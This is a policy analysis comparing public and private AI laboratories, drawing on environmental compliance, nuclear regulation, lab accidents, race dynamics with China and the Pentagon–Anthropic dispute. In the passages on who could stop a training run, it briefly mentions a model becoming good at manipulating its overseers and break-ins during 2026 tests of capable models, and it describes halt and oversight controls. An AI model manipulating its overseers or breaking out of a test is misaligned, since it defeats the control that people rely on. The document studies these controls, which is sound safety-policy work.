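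Konisky and Teodoro estimated how a public facility would differ from an otherwise similar private one, adjusting for factors such as the facility's size, its past violations, its state and the poverty of the surrounding area.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks air pollution rules | About 9 percent more likely |
| Power plant or hospital becomes a high-priority violator | About 20 percent more likely |
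| Water utility breaks health rules | 14 percent more violations |
| Water utility breaks testing and reporting rules | 29 percent more violations |
| Air pollution violator receives any sanction | 1 percent less likely |
| Air pollution violator receives a fine | About 20 percent less likely |
| Water violator faces formal enforcement | 3 percent less likely |

The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on punishment. All four gaps in violations were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. Of the three gaps in punishment, only the gap in fines was significant. The gaps in air pollution violations were small in absolute terms. About 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a typical year, so a 20 percent increase adds about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of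 large air polluter, not only power plants and hospitals, the difference in violations was no longer significant.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to the constraints on public managers. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Penalties are also less effective against public bodies, because a fine on a city's water utility takes money from the people the law is meant to protect, and the regulator can't close the city's only water supply.

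A public body may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam in the habitat of an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

If public utilities break the rules mainly because they lack money, a well-funded national AI laboratory could do better than a small town's waterworks. Water utilities are also subject to settled rules with routine tests, whereas there is no established test for whether a frontier model is safe.

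The difficulty of punishing a public body seems more likely to carry over. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, so if EFAI broke it, the Commission would have to fine a laboratory it had helped to found. Any fine would use up money meant for research, and closing the laboratory would be politically embarrassing. *L* in the inequality above would therefore be small.

Konisky did not think his results made a simple case for privatisation, which can bring problems such as a loss of accountability. He suggested governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

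### Nuclear plants that began to compete

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting the price of electricity, and electricity companies sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent producers. These producers sold power at market prices, so they kept more of the profit from running a plant well or cheaply. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

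*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. This method, called difference in differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. Suppose that incidents fell from 10 to 6 a year at the reactors that were sold and from 10 to 8 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be a fall of 2, since the other 2 would probably have happened anyway.

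Hausman found that safety, if anything, improved after the sales. The plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers also received less radiation. Safety did not appear to suffer even though the reactors produced more electricity, which could have made accidents more likely. But the safety estimates are imprecise, because accidents at nuclear plants are rare.

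Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, they did not find that safety got worse.

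The reactors were privately owned both before and after these sales, because the sellers were investor-owned utilities (Karney 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*). The results therefore can't show whether companies are safer than governments, but they do show that a stronger profit motive doesn't always make an operator careless.

Hausman thinks the owners took more care because an unsafe plant earns nothing while it is shut. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses

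1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

in revenue for each day it is out of service. An AI company has less to lose from an accident during a test. OpenAI could keep selling access to ChatGPT while it repaired its test environment.

Hausman also stresses that the incentive depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. Even then, an owner pays only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Hausman's data also can't directly measure the risk of one. She adds that an owner might skip repairs at a plant about to close, because there are few future profits to protect. An AI start-up running out of money could be in the same position.

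### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government once made the same agency responsible for both promoting a dangerous technology and keeping it safe. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants, and regulated their safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a comfortable alliance between electricity companies, the commission, and the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy.

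During the 1960s, critics said the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax, according to its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had to assess each plant's environmental effects itself instead of relying on the electricity company's report. The following year the commission opened hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core after an accident. Opponents of nuclear power accused it of hiding its engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. The hearings badly damaged its credibility.

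By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October of that year. The law divided the Atomic Energy Commission in two, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Department. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over most of the commission's other work.

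Benson looked for evidence that tougher regulation had made reactors safer. He found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1 percent longer to review had about 0.4 percent fewer minor safety incidents each month once it was running. Reactors licensed before the 1971 ruling had waited 21 months on average, and those under review at the time of the ruling waited 46 months. If Benson's relationship held over the whole of that increase, incidents would be lower by

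1 − (46 / 21)^(−0.4) ≈ 27 percent.

Benson cautions that his data can't prove that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Scrutiny began to increase around 1970, several years before Congress split the commission, so the split can't explain all of the change. Courts, state governments and campaigners were already forcing the commission to be stricter. Having an independent regulator also didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

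The 1974 law gave the NRC no general authority over the government's own weapons plants, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* notes, so the Energy Department supervised the safety of plants it owned and paid contractors to run. In 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the Energy Department.

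A contractor-operated AI laboratory would probably be overseen more like the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant than like a commercial nuclear power station. Unless the law creating the laboratory required a different arrangement, the department that wanted results from it would also decide whether the laboratory's work was safe.

### The laboratory lapses of 2014

In 2014, US agencies that were supposed to set an example for laboratory safety had a series of accidents. In June, staff at a bioterrorism laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to colleagues who did not have the right protection. The staff believed they had killed the bacteria, but they had used an unreliable procedure. Dozens of people may have come into contact with live anthrax, although none fell ill.

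On 1 July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a Food and Drug Administration storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland. An international agreement allows only two sites to keep the virus, and the campus is not one of them. Days later, CDC's leaders learned that their influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild flu sample with a deadly bird flu and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. Staff at the influenza laboratory had known of the contamination for about six weeks.

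None of these laboratories was trying to make a profit. The government paid for the work, employed the scientists and supervised safety. CDC also helped run the Federal Select Agent Program, whose rules applied to its own laboratories. To reduce the conflict of interest, the Agriculture Department led the inspection of CDC after the anthrax accident and found many violations. But in 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the programme was still not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw.

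A more independent regulator might not have prevented the anthrax accident. CDC's own investigation attributed it mainly to the lack of a written plan that senior scientists had reviewed. The laboratory's managers are responsible for such reviews, although an inspector could have asked to see the plan.

CDC responded openly once its leaders knew what had happened. It closed both laboratories, halted shipments from its high-security laboratories, and published an account of the anthrax accident within a month. In October, partly because of the accidents, the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which stopped work at universities that had not been involved.

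The lessons did not spread quickly through the government. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing the samples were dead.

These cases show that public ownership is not enough to make a laboratory careful, but not that private laboratories are safer. Companies that take no federal money have to disclose much less about their accidents, so the public record probably makes government laboratories look worse by comparison.

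### An outside regulator with a veto

Hastings-Woodhouse's report on a possible American government project has the most detailed safety rules for a public laboratory. It is meant for a government that has already decided to centralise the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. The lab would need the board's permission to train a model above each new level of compute and to use a finished model for certain kinds of internal research. Ordinary, reversible decisions would need a simple majority of the board, while riskier decisions would need a larger majority.

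A veto would constrain a public laboratory more effectively than a fine. A fine works only if the laboratory is harmed by losing the money, whereas a veto makes it illegal to start the work. Advice alone is weak, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee the nuclear weapons plants, and the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

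The board would also need independence from the laboratory's sponsors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing the nuclear board's appointment rules, under which the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. Fixed terms and a separate budget would also help, since a president could otherwise replace members who refused to approve a training run. In Europe, governments could give the veto over EFAI to a body other than the Commission.

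Finding board members would be hard because many people who understand frontier models work for the leading companies or would join the project themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse would look for them at METR, Redwood Research and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. She would limit the board to technical safety and leave military and diplomatic choices to others, although she accepts that fear of a foreign rival could still influence how much risk its members tolerated.

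### Who could stop a training run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a senior colleague on duty, whose only role would be to carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become good at manipulating people. The employee would then have about an hour to justify the halt in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether training could resume. The president could also order a halt.

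She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. An employee might misuse the power to sabotage the project, but short halts would cost little. If a run uses 100,000 chips at €2 each per hour, a one-hour halt wastes €200,000. Ten such false alarms in a month would waste €2 million, about 1.4 percent of the month's €144 million compute bill.

The laboratory would also have to pause at planned checkpoints before the main stage of training, before the later stages that refine the model, before staff began to use it in their work, and whenever they wanted to give it access to more systems or data. Work would continue only if the technical team could make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough.

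The NRC similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect less than one large core meltdown per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. With about 100 reactors, that would allow roughly one meltdown a century. Nobody has enough experience with frontier models to calculate a comparable figure.

Rules for stopping training would not have been enough in 2026, because the break-ins happened during tests of models that were already highly capable. A public laboratory would also need someone with the authority to shut down a test, and alarms that reached that person quickly. It would have to check its network connections regularly too, because a rule requiring permission to connect models to the internet would not have helped Anthropic's staff, who did not know they had connected theirs.

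On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large private developers to keep the technical means to throttle their systems. The law would ensure that developers could intervene, but each laboratory would still have to decide who may do so and protect that person afterwards.

### Compute for safety research

Safety researchers need chips to test their ideas, and they compete for those chips with colleagues building the next model. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

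A public laboratory's charter could make such a promise harder to break. If EFAI reserved a quarter of its compute for safety research, as in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, its safety researchers would have 25 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 2,850 chips running continuously. The governments that provide EFAI's machines could enforce the rule by giving those hours directly to the safety team, so that managers could not use them for other work before a deadline.

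Someone would have to define safety research, because much of it also makes models more useful. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents and also improves the product. An outside panel could decide which projects qualify, and the laboratory could publish how it used the reserved hours.

Chips may not be the main constraint if AI systems take over much of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if these systems made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing the work. She would set a hard limit on the speed-up so reviewers could keep up.

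### Dissent and disclosure

Even without shareholders, a public agency can face pressure to keep to a schedule despite safety concerns. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA was trying to keep to an ambitious schedule, and its managers challenged the advice until the contractor's managers withdrew it. The officials who gave final approval were not told about the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

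Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for employee dissent, based on one at the NRC. Three experts, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine each complaint and try to settle it. A representative could present the complaint so that the employee stayed anonymous, and the employee could appeal. She notes that government employees have sometimes suffered retaliation for using such channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation.

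Whistleblower law would also have to change. American law already protects employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an AI researcher might be unable to prove a specific danger before it was too late. Under one proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses, employees would be protected if they reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

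Employees of a secret lab would need this protection more than employees of a company would. Korbak and his colleagues could dispute their dismissal from OpenAI in public, whereas someone who revealed classified work could go to prison.

Outsiders would also need to see the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, because the people responsible for keeping a project on schedule may understate its risks. An auditor would check whether staff had followed the safety rules. The US defence secretary must already send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and publish them within 60 days except where that would endanger national security.

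A lab could meet a general duty to publish by choosing the tests that make it look best, so its charter should say in advance which tests it must run and when. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the technical teams to report to the board and auditors at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and each time "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra chips. If it grew 100-fold, reporting at every doubling would produce six reports, while reporting at every sixfold increase would produce two.

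Outside evaluators should also be free to choose what they investigate. OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine, and a public laboratory with the same power could keep evaluators from examining a period that would embarrass it. The charter could give evaluators access to all relevant records and let them publish their conclusions without the laboratory's consent, after removing details that would help an attacker.

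Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A laboratory that followed her rules strictly would therefore probably have to pause at some point until the science improved. She thinks a government should plan for that delay from the start. The rules would be hardest to keep once a pause was needed, because the government that wrote them could also change them.

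## Whether a public project would speed up the race

A public laboratory that paused for safety would slow AI development as a whole only if other developers did not use the pause to get ahead. A public laboratory that competed with private developers would add another developer to the race without restraining the existing ones. An exclusive national project would end the rivalry between companies in one country, but it would also combine their chips and staff and might alarm other governments. A multinational project could slow development if its members also limited work outside it.

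### A laboratory that starts behind

Critics of a CERN for AI sometimes predict that a new public laboratory would be two or three model generations behind the leading companies unless those companies stopped and waited. A "generation" has no fixed size, but defining it as a tenfold increase in training compute makes the claim easier to check.

EFAI's largest model might get about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Suppose the largest training runs then quadruple each year, as Epoch AI expected the leading companies' total compute to do in 2026. By mid-2027, when EFAI should have just started work, a frontier run would take

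(5 × 10²⁶) × 4 × 4 = 8 × 10²⁷ operations,

about 220 times as many as EFAI's. That is 2.3 generations, so the critics are roughly right about EFAI. They would be wrong about a much richer laboratory. The one that the Centre for Future Generations designed would have about a seventh of the compute that OpenAI probably has now, which puts it less than one generation behind.

A newcomer can also save some compute by studying open models and skipping ideas that have failed for others. But the leading companies keep their best methods secret, and at least one has started to improve its models faster.

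METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A computer can grade these tasks, so the result may not hold for messier work. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check the figure closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

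Suppose a public laboratory could match each of Anthropic's models 18 months after Anthropic finished it. If Anthropic worked twice as fast as before, that delay would equal 36 months of progress at the old pace. It would equal about 25 months if Anthropic worked 1.4 times as fast and about 52 months if it worked 2.9 times as fast.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI itself. A public laboratory could get some of this help by paying for commercial models, but a company can use its best model for research before anyone else can buy it. METR also found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

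Some commentators think very little time is left. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. If these extrapolations are right, a laboratory that opens in 2027 will probably come too late to affect the outcome.

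### What one more developer adds

By Epoch AI's figures, EFAI's computing time is roughly 0.02 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, so its own training runs would barely change the pace of development. EFAI might slow the leading companies slightly by hiring some of their staff.

Its ideas could have a much larger effect. Suppose EFAI, or one of the start-ups in SPRIND's contest, published a method that cut the compute needed for training to a tenth. If better methods normally halve the compute needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a tenfold cut is worth

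8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

of ordinary progress in methods, and every developer could use it. Few research programmes produce anything so valuable, and the companies might have found the same method themselves. But a competing laboratory whose research succeeded would probably speed up the whole field, unless it kept the results secret or worked mainly on safety.

### Merging one country's developers

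In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. At the time, METR was gathering evidence that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace. A company that slows down alone loses ground to others, but an exclusive national project would remove domestic competitors.

Forethought compares a single Western project with several, factor by factor.

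| Factor | How a single project might help | What might offset this |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | It would have no Western rivals | Its own teams might compete, and companies would no longer try to outdo one another on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could give it a larger lead and more time to slow down | China might speed up too, and bureaucracy could slow the project |
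| Theft of model weights | It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help | Spies might try harder and start earlier |
| Concentration of power | Its founders could write in checks and balances | No other Western project would be strong enough to restrain it |

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but finds the overall answer very unclear. It also points out that regulation could reduce racing between separate companies, for example by requiring a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model.

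Pooling compute would give the project a large one-time gain. If five equally large developers merged, the project would have five times as much compute as each had before. A company that quadrupled its compute every year would need about 14 months to grow that much. The developers would also share their secret methods and stop repeating one another's experiments. This could matter more than the extra compute, since METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

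A faster American project could still leave more time for safety, because a country with a larger lead can slow down later without being overtaken. If American companies would build a dangerously capable system in 36 months and Chinese companies in 48, for example, the American lead would be 12 months.

| Scenario | United States ready | China ready | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No national project | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
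| US works 25 percent faster and China does not respond | 28.8 months | 48 months | 19.2 months |
| Both work 25 percent faster | 28.8 months | 38.4 months | 9.6 months |
| Bureaucracy halves the American gain and China works 25 percent faster | 32 months | 38.4 months | 6.4 months |

If both countries speed up by the same proportion, the American lead shrinks. China's response also affects how soon the danger arrives. If the United States used its entire lead for caution, the first dangerous system would appear when China was ready to build one. That would be after 48 months if China did not respond to the American project, and after about 38 months if it did. The project would therefore make the danger arrive sooner if it led China to speed up, or if American officials did not use their lead to slow down.

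### The case for a secure lead

Aschenbrenner thinks a large lead is the best hope for safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that controlling superhuman AI might require a delay of perhaps six months at a critical point. A country with a two-year lead could take that time and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind.

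He considers a safety treaty unrealistic. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would suspect the others of breaking it.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues for a government project partly because separate companies would have to coordinate before any of them could safely slow down. Under his plan, the United States would also offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. He compares this to the offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs.

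The plan works only if officials are willing to use the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines them considering a three-month delay just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident a government project would handle such a choice well. Forethought adds that a government might find a pause politically harder if it had created the project to beat China.

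### Whether rivals would attack the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would not wait for an American Manhattan Project to succeed, because China would be in danger whatever happened. They reason that if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be at risk, and if it kept control, it could dominate China.

China could begin by spying on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to quietly corrupt the training process, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the data centre, or as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that an underground site would solve the problem, because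 it would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers and could stop any of them from seeking a monopoly. To keep MAIM stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke each kind of attack on an AI project, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

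Whether China attacked would depend on what it believed about the project. Let *s* be the chance, in China's view, that the project would give the United States a decisive advantage, and *D* the harm to China if it did. Let *a* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *W* the expected cost of American retaliation. China has a reason to attack when

*a* × *s* × *D* > *W*.

If *D* is 100, *W* is 10 and *a* is 50 percent, China would attack only if it estimated *s* at more than 20 percent. An official American programme to win the race might raise that estimate from 5 to 30 percent, even if it used the same chips and researchers as private companies had. But a private company close to superintelligence could cause the same alarm, so leaving development to companies would not remove the danger.

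Judging by past cases, China would be more likely to use covert sabotage than bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged machines at an Iranian enrichment plant, but unlike the United States, neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

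Covert attacks could still lead to a wider conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

### When the reasons for racing are reasons to stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act to protect themselves.

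A country would gain such an advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise its rivals could keep up. But sudden improvement would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Losing control would be catastrophic if the system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower.

Katzke and Futerman see few ways to run such a race without risking war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States could try to hide its project, but China would probably notice the electricity use, construction and supply chains. China might also refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

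They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. These are their illustrative payoffs, with higher numbers better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
| United States races | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

Let *q* be the chance, in the view of the United States, that China will hold back. On average, the United States gets 10*q* if it holds back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) if it races. Holding back is better when

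10*q* > *q* + 1,

which means that *q* must be more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, a little trust is enough.

The answer changes if winning is worth more. If a country that raced alone got 9 instead of 2, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that China would too. If that figure were above 10, the United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over how much winning is worth. He expects a winning democracy to be able to make the world safer. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would still have to avoid a war, control its AI and preserve its own democracy.

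They also describe a case where the United States would race despite the danger. The United States believes that its project has a 10 percent chance of losing control, but that holding back would leave a 20 percent chance of China building superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. If reliable inspections cut the risk from China to below 10 percent, the United States would do better to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, from its own mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

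In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) expect AGI to be useful in many fields rather than a "wonder weapon", so the country that applies it most widely would gain the most. They fear that a secret military project would start a race the United States might lose, because China is expanding its electricity supply five times as fast. They prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo. But Apollo was also a race, against the Soviet Union, so presenting an AI project as peaceful would not necessarily slow the race.

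### How China might respond

These writers predict how China would respond, but they do not document a Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence. China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, with state support. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That August it published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. These policies suggest that the government wanted widespread use of AI at least as much as a lead at the frontier, although they would not reveal a secret military programme.

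Chinese leaders have also expressed interest in international rules. Premier Li Qiang has said that AI development should have a red line that nobody crosses, and in July 2025 he proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements commit China to little, but an American project openly aimed at beating China would make them harder to follow up.

The Soviet reaction to the Manhattan Project is the closest precedent. Stalin's spies told him about the project during the war, but the Soviet effort stayed small, partly because the country had few resources to spare. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. China might likewise respond more strongly to a dramatic demonstration of what AI can do than to the creation of an American project.

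Imitation and theft seem the most likely responses, because they carry less risk of war than an attack. China has fewer of the best chips, but in 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Nvidia's chips gave only two to three times more performance for the money than comparable Chinese ones. The Chinese government also has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, so it might merge them faster. Forethought also mentions a possible blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade would slow American development, but it would also disrupt China's economy and could start a war.

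### A multinational project

A multinational laboratory would be another, better-funded competitor unless its members also limited large training runs elsewhere, as the members of MAGIC would.

Even with such limits, countries outside the agreement could catch up. Suppose members stopped increasing their compute and the strongest outsider had a tenth as much. If the outsider quadrupled its compute every year, it would match them in about 20 months. If members withheld enough chips to limit it to doubling each year, it would need about 40 months. A small group of countries could therefore gain some time, but it would eventually need to bring the outsider into the agreement or let its own laboratory speed up again.

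Whether China joined would also matter. A project that included only American allies might look to China like a larger Manhattan Project. Membership would give China less reason to sabotage the work, but it would make secret training methods harder to protect.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the case for such a project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought published unfinished and does not currently plan to continue.

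Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. Telling them apart looks harder now that leading developers use many of the same chips and models for research and for their customers. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre fairly easily, but would need much more access to learn what they were being used for.

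### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some critics of a CERN for AI think the world needs enforcement more than research. They would rather create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments would first agree on red lines for AI, and the agency would then check that developers respected them. At an international AI summit in India in 2026, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis both called for an institution modelled on the IAEA.

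An inspection agency would not add another developer or produce new training methods for companies to copy. It would also cost far less than a multinational laboratory. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, less than a third of CERN's. But inspections alone would not slow anyone down. Governments would still have to agree on limits and enforce them, as they would with a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would do so, because armed forces want some of the abilities that a treaty would ban, such as hacking.

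The IAEA's record is mixed. It failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

Supporters of a public laboratory reply that inspectors need experience at the frontier to know what to look for. The IAEA has inspected nuclear programmes without building weapons itself. When it dismantled Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, it borrowed specialists from countries that had nuclear weapons.

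METR does not build frontier models either, yet its staff concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. Limited access was a clearer problem than lack of expertise. METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and had to accept the company's redactions. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence, despite their experience building the models.

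Even so, a worldwide agency would need many more experts than METR sent to Anthropic, and it would have to examine companies that did not want to cooperate. It could train some of those experts in a small laboratory. The IAEA has laboratories near Vienna where scientists analyse the samples that inspectors collect. An AI agency's laboratory could let inspectors practise on older models and test developers' claims, and it would not need the newest chips or a plan to catch up with the companies.

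## What governments might do with control of frontier AI

The safety argument for a public project assumes that a government would use its leverage over developers to make AI safer. In early 2026, the US government used its leverage to press Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for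 the Northern District of California, 2026).

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by the military and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

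Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. jhallard adds that governments have mostly used the act to redirect heavy industry and medical supplies, and that it may not let officials compel a company to create a new product, such as a retrained model.

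Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

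The department mainly argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Officials also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude when the military needed it. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

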